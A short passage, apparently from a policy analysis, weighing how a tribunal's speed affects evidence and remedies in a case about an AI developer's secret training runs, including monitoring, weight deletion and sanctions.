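Speed would help most with the charge about the sixth run. Temporary files from a secret job may survive on the machines for a few months, while the engineers still remember the work. After four years, the respondent has probably replaced much of the equipment, and some of the engineers work elsewhere. If the first order came too late to save those files, more time would not make up for the loss, and the complainant would probably lose on that charge.

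The slow tribunal could still decide the charge about the four later runs, because most of the evidence is in the code and checkpoints that the technical body can collect at the start. The tribunal should declare the breach and order monitoring, but leave the weights alone unless the experts find they are still unusually capable. If the respondent published the weights before the first order arrived, deleting them would achieve nothing on either timetable, and the tribunal would have to rely on monitoring, loss of chips and sanctions.
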